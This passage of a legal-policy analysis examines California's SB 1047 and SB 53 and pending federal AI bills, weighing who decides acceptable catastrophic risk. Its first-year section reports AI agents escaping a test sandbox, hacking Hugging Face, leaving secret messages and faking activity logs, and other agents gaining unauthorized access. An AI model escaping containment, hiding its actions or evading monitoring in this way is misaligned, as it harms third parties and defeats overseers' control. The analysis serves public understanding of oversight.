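The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol that described its tests and the conditions under which it would shut the model down. It had to publish the protocol, with redactions for public safety and trade secrets, and show the Attorney General the full text on request. Before using or releasing the model, it had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. From 2026, it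 had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the audit report. It had to report any safety incident within 72 hours.

SB 1047 would have required a company to send the state a statement of compliance, in which a senior officer estimated the risk that following the protocol would not be enough to prevent a critical harm. The company could have submitted the statement up to 30 days after the model's first use or release, and nobody in government would have had to respond to it.

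For a first violation, the maximum civil penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum would be $10 million and then $30 million, which is small compared with the $500 million in damage that counted as a critical harm. The Attorney General could also seek damages, including punitive damages, which would probably have worried a large company more.

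### What makes a risk unreasonable

The central clause forbade a developer to use or release a model "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The bill did not define the phrase, but it comes from negligence law, where courts have long had to decide which risks a careful person may take. One well-known explanation is a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A person must take a precaution if its cost, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

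B < P × L

If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of enabling a cyberattack that would cost $10 billion, the expected loss is $1 million. Under the formula, the developer must install a safeguard that would eliminate the danger for $200,000, but may leave the danger in place if the only effective safeguard costs $5 million. Courts do not apply the formula mechanically, but it shows that a reasonableness test sets no maximum level of danger, because the acceptable level depends on the cost of reducing it. The calculation also needs a probability, and Russell had told the Senate a year earlier that the science of estimating one for AI was in its infancy.

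The bill listed four considerations to help courts judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, none of them conclusive: the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it investigated and managed the risks. A careful company might still fail to discover that a model was dangerous and release it. Read literally, the central clause would have made that release illegal, because it referred to the risk, not the company's care. A court might have interpreted the two parts of the bill together and excused the company, but the text did not settle the matter.

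#### Did the bill authorize reasonable catastrophic risks?

One can argue that the legislature accepted reasonable risks by forbidding only unreasonable ones. Lawmakers included mass casualties in the bill's definition of harm but did not require zero risk. In the bill's findings, they wrote that the state should recognize the benefits of AI "while avoiding the most severe risks", which suggests that they meant to balance the two. A company that released a model with a small chance of causing disaster could have told its critics that it had obeyed a democratic law on catastrophic risk.

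But declining to forbid something is different from approving it. Companies could already release such models legally, and the bill would only have narrowed that freedom. By contrast, a reactor license makes lawful an activity that would otherwise be unlawful. SB 1047 also stated that its duties were additional to those under other laws and did not relieve anyone of them. Compliance might have affected a lawsuit, but the bill did not offer companies general permission.

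Nobody in government would have set an acceptable level of risk. The bill used the word "unreasonable" instead of setting a limit, and the state agency could only offer guidance on what the word meant. The Attorney General would have considered whether a risk was unreasonable when deciding whether to sue, and a court would have decided it for one model at a time. If a company took a 1% chance of catastrophe and no catastrophe occurred, public bodies might never have decided whether that risk was reasonable.

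In some cases, the Attorney General could have acted before a disaster by asking a court for an injunction. Calvin said California law allows injunctions against acts that threaten irreparable injury, a standard he called high but reachable. To prevent a release, however, the Attorney General would have needed to learn of the danger in time. The published protocol might have helped. Employees might have helped too, because the bill protected those who told the state about an unreasonable risk, even if their employer had broken no law.

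#### Did it only restate negligence law?

The opposite argument is that SB 1047 restated a duty AI companies already had under existing law. In its analysis of the bill, the California Senate Judiciary Committee cited a section of the state's Civil Code that makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. Calvin described reasonable care as the most common standard in existing tort law, which compensates people for wrongful injuries.

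SB 1047's standard of care mostly matched that of ordinary negligence law, but the rest of the bill went further. A negligence case requires an injury, so a company that recklessly released a dangerous model and harmed nobody would usually owe nothing. Under SB 1047, the release itself would have been a violation, although the August amendments limited the main penalties to cases of harm or imminent threat. The bill would also have required companies to publish a protocol, hire an auditor and report near misses within 72 hours, which negligence law does not. These requirements would have given the Attorney General and the public evidence that they otherwise might not have had until a trial.

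Scott Wiener played down how much was new, saying in a press release from his office that his bill "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made". Making those commitments enforceable is a real change, since a company can otherwise abandon them when a competitor gets ahead. But codifying them also lets the industry decide what the law requires. The instruction to compare a developer's protocol with those of similar developers could have had the same effect, especially with so few companies to compare. Because no consideration was conclusive, a court could still have found that every leading company was taking an unreasonable risk.

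SB 1047 is best understood as a partial ban. It would have forbidden some catastrophic risks and left the others as legal as before, without a public decision that they were acceptable.

### OpenAI's opposition and the votes

OpenAI opposed the amended bill in a letter to Wiener on 21 August, the same day as Anthropic's second letter, and stressed its support for federal regulation (OpenAI, 2024). Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wanted national rules instead of "a patchwork of state laws" (OODA Loop, *OpenAI exec says California's AI safety bill might slow progress*). He also warned that the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California (ANSA, *OpenAI opposes California AI bill*, 2024). Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*,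 2024).

OpenAI's letter is hard to connect to any change in the bill's text, unlike Anthropic's July letter. OpenAI mainly asked for Congress to act, which Wiener could not grant. Fifteen months earlier, Altman had asked Congress to require licenses, which would have restricted OpenAI more than SB 1047. The two positions are consistent if OpenAI objected only to regulation by individual states. But a company can also easily support strict federal regulation when Congress seems unlikely to pass it.

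Like OpenAI, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) opposed the bill. In a letter to the Speaker of the Assembly, they credited the amendments with adding flexibility and clarity but said there were "still substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill".

The state Senate first passed the bill in May by 32 to 1, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The Assembly passed the amended version on 28 August by 48 to 16, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Ghaffary (2024) reported the vote that evening as 41 to 9, probably because some members added their votes later. The Senate approved the Assembly's changes the next day by 29 to 9, according to Scott Wiener's office, though the wiki gives 30 to 9. Support in the Senate had weakened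 since May, but the majorities were still large.

### The veto and the sponsors' replies

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, questioned whether regulation should be based on a model's cost and the computing behind it rather than on the system's actual risks. He wrote that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill "could give the public a false sense of security". Engadget's *Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* quoted his explanation that smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous.

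Newsom identified a real weakness, since the agency could not have lowered the $100 million threshold even if cheaper models became dangerous. But that weakness is a better argument for covering more models than for covering none. The bill would not have covered small models, so the veto changed nothing for them and kept the new duties from applying to large ones.

His phrase fits another problem better. People who heard that California had banned unreasonable catastrophic risks might have assumed that the government checked each model before its release, which it would not have done. The public would have had a legal standard, a company's redacted protocol and an auditor the company had hired. These protections are useful but weaker than "banned" suggests.

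The governor also complained that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) quotes his objection that it instead applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems. Judging systems by their use resembles the approach that IBM's Christina Montgomery recommended to the Senate in 2023, and it would do equally little to stop someone who set out to misuse a general-purpose model.

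Newsom agreed that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting, according to California Compute, and he announced that experts would help the state develop a different approach. The legislature could have overridden his veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but it did not. The bill had passed the Assembly with 48 votes, six short of two-thirds.

The sponsors argued that delay was risky. Calvin said in a statement from Scott Wiener's office that threats might emerge quickly and called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety". Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, another sponsor, said Newsom had given up the country's most promising chance to put responsible guardrails on AI. Her group also appealed to public opinion in its press release, *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public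 Support* (2024), although supporting a safety bill is different from consenting to the risks it would have left in place.

Responding to the suggestion that the dangers were speculative, Wiener told KQED that people were already trying to cause the harms in the bill, and that the question was whether large AI models would make it easier to shut down an electric grid or build a chemical weapon. The following year he introduced SB 53, which relied mainly on disclosure. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it contrasted the bill with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. That description fits the February version of SB 1047, which included compulsory guidance, better than the version Newsom vetoed, which let companies write their own safety protocols.

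## What does California's SB 53 leave developers to decide?

SB 53 leaves each developer to decide how much catastrophic risk it will take. The largest developers must publish the limits they set for themselves, and the state can fine them for breaking those limits or lying about them, but no official may block a model's release. Governor Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. It was the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

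### How the veto led to a disclosure law

After the veto, Newsom convened the promised experts as the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Their June report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), described its approach as "trust but verify". It recommended transparency, reports of adverse events, and regulatory thresholds that could adapt over time, according to the National Law Review's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (2025).

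SB 1047 would have forbidden companies to take an unreasonable risk and left courts to decide which risks were unreasonable. The working group wanted legislation to be "evidence-based", as Inside Global Tech (2025) put it, and most of the evidence about frontier models was held by the companies that built them. On that view, it makes sense to make the evidence public before debating limits.

After the final report came out, Scott Wiener's office changed SB 53 to match the recommendations more closely (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*). An analysis for the California State Assembly described the amended bill as "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch".

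The new bill had no ban on unreasonable risk, no duty of care, no shutdown requirement and no yearly independent audit. It kept the published safety plan, incident reports and whistleblower protections. It relies more on trust than on verification. A large company must describe how it uses outside evaluators and, at each release, how far they were involved, but it could apparently answer that they were not involved at all.

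### Which companies and which dangers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

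SB 53 dropped SB 1047's $100 million cost threshold, so cheaper computing cannot take a model outside the law. But a well-funded company with few customers would not count as a large frontier developer, however capable its model. It would not need a safety framework, though it would have to publish some basic facts at release, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The act's fines apply only to large frontier developers, so the company would not be fined for ignoring these duties.

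The act defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
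- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes harm from lawful federal government activity and from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

These figures set the size of the harm, but the Legislature did not say how likely that harm must be before the risk is "material". Each company has to draw its own line somewhere between a chance of one in a hundred, which surely qualifies, and one in a trillion, which surely does not.

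### What developers must do

| Duty | Who owes it | When | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Review every year, publish material changes within 30 days | The public |
| Release report | All frontier developers, but only large ones must summarize risk assessments | Before or at release | The public |
| Summary of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services |
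| Incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in urgent cases |

The framework has to cover ten topics, but for each one the company only has to describe how it "approaches" the matter. The topics include the thresholds the company uses to recognize dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it decides before a release whether its safeguards are adequate. The company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, if it explains why and keeps the originals for five years.

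A company does not need a release report for a model it uses only internally, because the act defines deployment as giving a model to a third party. Instead, the company sends a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warned in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that companies have a reason to skip risk assessments, or to do them badly, if the law makes them report assessments without setting a minimum standard. SB 53 reduces this problem by requiring the company to explain in its framework how it assesses internal use, and then to follow the framework. But the company still chooses how demanding the assessment is.

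Developers must report what the act calls a critical safety incident, which can be any of these:

- theft of a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), or tampering with them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has actually come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

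The act protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the Attorney General or a federal authority if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. An employee can therefore report a danger even if the company has followed its own framework. If a company punishes an employee and the report was a contributing factor, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their directors every quarter.

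The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. For a company that barely counts as large, this fine is 0.2% of annual revenue. Under SB 1047, the maximum for a first violation would have been at least ten times as much.

### How a company can keep its promises and still be dangerous

SB 53 allows fines against large developers for four kinds of failure: not publishing or sending a required document, making a false or misleading statement, not reporting an incident, and not complying with their own framework. The law does not list releasing a dangerous model as a violation.

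Suppose a company's framework treats a model as biologically dangerous only if at least half of a group of untrained volunteers could make a pathogen with its help. The company tests a new model and finds that 30% of the volunteers could. Because this is below the threshold, the company adds no safeguards, summarizes the result accurately in its release report and starts selling the model. Most people would consider this reckless. But the company published a framework, followed it and told the truth, so it seems to have complied with SB 53.

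Suppose a competitor promised to add safeguards at 10%, measured 15% and released its model without them. The Attorney General could fine the competitor up to $1 million, although its model is the less dangerous of the two. A company that wants to avoid fines therefore has a reason to promise little or write vaguely.

The Attorney General would have one plausible argument against the first company. Under the act, the thresholds are meant to identify capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk", and a model that helps 30% of novices make a pathogen clearly could, so a framework that misses such a model might not comply. The company could reply that the act requires it to describe how it defines its thresholds but sets no limit on how high they can be. The wording seems to favor the company, though a court might be reluctant to accept that argument in such an extreme case.

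SB 53 also lets a company loosen its framework. The company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the justification. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all already weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development if their models approached certain red lines, according to an assessment by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute described in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

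The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports from developers, and it or the Attorney General may send them to the Legislature, the Governor or the federal government. The Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but only the Legislature can change them. Under the act, nobody in the state government can reject a framework, set a threshold, order a test, or delay or recall a model. The Attorney General can still use other California laws against a developer, because SB 53 does not weaken them.

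### Should disclosure come first?

The best argument for starting with disclosure is that nobody in 2025 knew how to write a good limit. Dario Amodei had told the Senate in 2023 that without reliable tests, regulation would be a rubber stamp. If the Legislature had picked a number, it would probably have guessed it or borrowed it from the companies. Published frameworks let outsiders compare the companies' limits and criticize the weak ones, and incident reports show how well the limits work. Arnold and Llerena argued that real incidents can help settle political disagreements as well as factual ones.

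SB 53 also made existing promises enforceable, as SB 1047 would have done. The Legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail to protect the public. There was also a political argument for a disclosure law, because after SB 1047 the realistic alternative in California may have been no law. Wiener told KQED that he had worked hard with the governor on a bill that was meaningful "and that he would sign".

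The counterargument is that people can know about a risk without having any say in it. A Californian who reads a company's framework and finds the threshold alarming can complain, stop using the product or write to a legislator, but none of these prevents the release. Boycotting a chatbot also does not protect anyone from a pathogen that somebody else makes with it. The act exempts internal-use, incident and whistleblower reports from the state's public records law, so the public does not see them.

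SB 53 does not require the state to act on what it learns from developers' disclosures, and there is no level of reported danger at which a company would need permission to continue. The act also does not require developers to take due care. The Legislature seems to have understood these limits, since it wrote in the act's findings that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

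Both sides can agree that disclosure is better than secrecy, but they differ on how long a state should collect information before it sets a limit. Even the case for waiting depends on the law revealing the important information, which it largely failed to do in the summer of 2026.

### The first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. By February, a watchdog group was alleging that OpenAI had violated it over the model GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI said it believed it was in compliance, and that a statement in the model's safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous language in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. State officials would not confirm or deny an investigation. Whoever was right, the dispute shows a difficulty with making companies follow their own rules. A company that writes an ambiguous rule can also be the first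 to interpret it, and a court will review that interpretation only if the Attorney General brings a case.

#### The Hugging Face hack

In July, while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, AI agents escaped from the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its agents had carried it out. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, and Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover those incidents either.

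The Hugging Face attack killed or injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the deception category could apply. That category excludes tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour in question, a narrower exclusion than KQED described when it reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena pointed out that OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill and, as far as they knew, had not planned for an attack on a real company.

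They were less sure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, because public reports in July did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Better evidence came in late August, when the research nonprofit METR found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, as Mission Local reported. Faking logs looks a lot like using deception to subvert monitoring. Snow gave his view more than two weeks before METR's report, so it does not settle the question.

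The remaining question is whether the incident showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena thought this would be the hardest part to prove, since the attack did limited damage and came far short of mass injury. One could reply that hundreds of agents attacking a company without instructions is good evidence that a much worse attack is possible. The act does not say how large an increase is material, so in practice the developer makes the first judgment when it decides whether to file a report. SB 53 therefore leaves developers some discretion over what they report to the state and how much risk they take.

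Even a mandatory report would have contained little. The act requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. It does not let the Office of Emergency Services demand more. Arnold and Llerena wanted to know how secure the test environment had been, how long OpenAI took to notice the breach, and whether there had been earlier warnings. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, learned much more than a report under SB 53 would have contained. But according to Mission Local, OpenAI limited their investigation to 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards had been.

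The number of incidents companies have reported under SB 53 is not public. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to begin its annual reports until January 2027, and those will contain only anonymized totals. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

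#### New York, Illinois and proposals to amend the law

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 also require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. Arnold and Llerena found that both define the term exactly as California does, so the same doubts about the Hugging Face hack would arise under them. New York goes further on speed and supervision. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she announced a 72-hour reporting deadline, compared with California's 15 days, and a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. A shorter deadline helps only if companies have to report the incident. Arnold and Llerena also criticized limits on sharing what companies disclose about internal use, citing the example of a report "locked away in a state agency in Illinois". They recommended defining reportable incidents more broadly, giving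 officials power to investigate, and letting agencies update the rules.

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, called in August for California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for behavior that could breach another organization's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That would address the Hugging Face hack fairly directly, but it would not change who decides how much risk is acceptable.

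KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reported that in early September, Wiener and two legislators from New York and Illinois called on the leading companies to set up an industry-wide safety pact. The lawmakers were asking for voluntary cooperation even though all three states had already passed frontier AI laws.

#### The state turns to older laws

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI. On 16 November he sued the company, alleging that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). His two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, rest on older and more general laws. A violation of SB 53 could in principle support the unfair competition claim,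 which covers unlawful business practices, but the title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* does not cite the act.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give the state detailed information about all the incidents. No court has ruled on the allegations, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* noted that the figure does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports. If OpenAI did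 make this admission, the state seems to have learned the number from its own investigation rather than from SB 53's reporting system.

The remedies may explain Bonta's choice of laws. He asked for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million, but he also asked the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Apart from its whistleblower rules, SB 53 provides only for fines against developers. According to IBTimes UK, California argues in its nuisance claim that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, so a judge may have to decide whether the risk was worth taking, which SB 53 does not address.

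Four nonprofits had filed a broader case earlier that month against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's penalties, so the nonprofits also used the unfair competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' warnings about catastrophe and asserts that the companies "must be stopped". The groups want a court to restrain all five, although California's legislature had chosen a year earlier to let developers set their own limits.

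## Which federal bills would require permission before a model is built or released?

Only a few of the federal bills pending in December 2026 would make a developer wait for an official's consent. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, comes closest to a full licensing system. Jayapal's charter bill, Schiff's MONITOR Act and Gottheimer and Lawler's American AI Security Act would also make developers wait, though the last only until a deadline passed. Most of the other proposals would let a company go ahead unless somebody stopped it. One of these is Hawley and Blumenthal's sequel to their 2023 framework, although some press reports described the sequel as an approval law.

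### Mandatory testing without a pass mark

On 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate. It would apply to AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations and to any company that had taken steps to start training one. The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a testing program. Developers would have to take part and give the Secretary of Energy whatever materials the program needed, which could include a model's code, training data and weights. A company that failed to do both could not deploy its model. Violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about $55 million a day, so it could afford the minimum fine, but the actual fine could be higher.

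A developer would have to submit its model for testing, but the model would not have to pass. The bill contains no safety criteria that a model must meet before deployment, although Nextgov reported that it does. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* more accurately described a duty to submit models for testing before they reach the market. The department would send the developer a formal report on the risks it had found and could recommend ways to contain them, but the developer could ignore the recommendations. If the testers found that a model switched off its own monitoring in one trial out of five, the company could still put it on sale the day it received the report.

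The department would still have some leverage. The bill does not define participation, so the Secretary could argue that a developer has not participated until the tests are finished, in which case slow testing would delay a release. Delays seem likely because, as Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) pointed out, the bill provides no new funding. The blog concluded that the bill gives the department no regulatory authority but would work as "a de facto regulatory scheme" and was certain to turn into active regulation. The blog is too confident about this, because Congress would have to pass another law first. But the power to demand a model's weights is considerable, and SB 53 gives California officials no comparable power.

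The tests would measure how likely a system was to be involved in an "adverse AI incident". The term covers weaponization by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, deception of the system's operators, loss of control, and significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets. Loss of control includes any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction". Every chatbot sometimes does this, so no current model would pass if Congress required models to avoid everything on the list. The list is still a reasonable guide to what the department should record.

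Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would give elected lawmakers control over which models it covers. The Secretary could propose a new definition of an advanced system, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution, which has to pass in the same way as a bill. The drawback is that the law would be slow to adapt. If better algorithms let a company build an equally dangerous model with half as much computing, the department could not require tests of it until Congress approved a new definition.

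Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on standards, certification and licensing. The department would have to develop options, including nationalization, for dealing with superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill is a sensible response to the doubts about measurement that Amodei and Russell raised in 2023, because a federal program with access to the models could improve the measurements. But until Congress used the results, each company would still decide which risks to take. The bill has no preemption clause, so state laws such as SB 53 would remain in force.

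### A license for advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would halt construction of new data centers until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. The bill that he and Casar introduced on 23 September would regulate the models directly.

The Sanders–Casar bill would permanently forbid anyone in the United States to build or deploy artificial superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reported that a system would count as superintelligence if it outperformed humans in most cognitive domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out actions to destroy or disempower humanity. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a system must combine long-term autonomy, human-level performance in most domains and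 the potential to modify itself in ways that could escape human control. A system that could destroy or disempower humanity but fell short of human performance in most domains would therefore be illegal under the Sanders–Casar bill, but the Energy Department would not classify it as superintelligence under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

Sanders and Casar narrowed their bill's definition of superintelligence during September. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains, which a prosecutor might have applied to models already on sale. By 23 September, a system had to exceed human performance in most domains, according to the press release *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, published by the Orlando Advocate. The narrower version still leaves room for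 dispute, because a model might outperform the average person in most domains long before it outperformed experts.

For systems below that line, the bill would begin with an immediate pause on advanced AI work. The sponsors' section-by-section summary defines advanced AI as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

The pause would end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. Its length would depend heavily on the president, who nominates department heads, and on Congress, which funds departments. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by quickly filling them with people who would write lenient rules.

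After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department, Stan reported. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the company would have to submit a plan before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public. According to Tom's Guide, the department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it, and a company that broke the law could lose its authorization to operate.

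These provisions have all the elements of a license, including the power to refuse. The 2023 framework was unclear about whether a company, a training run or a release needed permission, but the Sanders–Casar bill would give the department a role in all three.

Under the bill, no company could apply for a license to build superintelligence, however good its safeguards, and the department would have no power to make an exception. Federal law treats nuclear technology in a similar way, since a company may apply for permission to run a reactor but not to build a bomb. The sponsors compared the bill's penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. People could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

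Nobody can measure a model's abilities before training, so a company with a charter and an approved plan might still end up with a prohibited model. According to Tom's Guide, certain company decision-makers could go to prison for violating the law recklessly, so a result they honestly did not expect would probably not lead to a sentence. The company still could not lawfully keep the model, and the department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

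The boundary is less clear for what the bill calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Roll Call reported that the bill would ban systems that display them. Read strictly, such a ban could cover almost every frontier model and might leave the department little to license. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, had faked parts of their activity logs. But Stan described self-modification as a warning sign to watch for, and according to the sponsors' summary, the agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. On that milder reading, a developer would have to fix a model before release instead of abandoning it. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems.

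Apart from these prohibitions, the department would write the rules, with advice from a board of experts. Congress would declare one kind of risk unacceptable and let officials decide which other risks to allow.

Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a researcher in OpenAI's safety systems group and a Google DeepMind engineer, who said he was not speaking for his employer. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". The main objection, according to the Associated Press, is that China could keep developing AI while American companies paused. Sanders accepted that avoiding the most dangerous systems would ultimately require an agreement with China, and cited Ronald Reagan's nuclear negotiations with the Soviet Union as a precedent. His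 bill would make such agreements a goal of American policy but would not delay the domestic pause until they were reached.

### The FRONTIER Act's licensed auditors

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wrote the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The bill would require registration, in the terms used so far, although its wording could easily be mistaken for a licensing requirement. A large frontier developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement on file at the Department of Commerce. The statement lists only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the bill gives officials no stated power to reject it. A company that failed to file would pay $10,000 a day, a hundredth of the minimum in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

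The bill's definition of catastrophic risk closely follows SB 53's, with the same thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. It divides developers of models above 10^26 operations into three tiers, with more duties at each tier:

| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main additional duties |
|---|---|---|---|
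| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Release reports, and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published safety framework, yearly compliance audit, registration |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed auditor |

The bill is stronger than SB 53 in two respects. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post, would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks after inviting public comment. Officials could therefore reject a danger threshold set so high that no model ever reaches it. Developers would also have to report any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt, so the Hugging Face attack would probably have qualified.

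The bill would license only the auditors, which it calls independent verification organizations. To get a license, an applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for assessing developers. The Under Secretary would have to find every part of the plan adequate to ensure "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this phrase, which is rare in AI legislation. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Gary Marcus suggested a similar test to the Senate in 2023.

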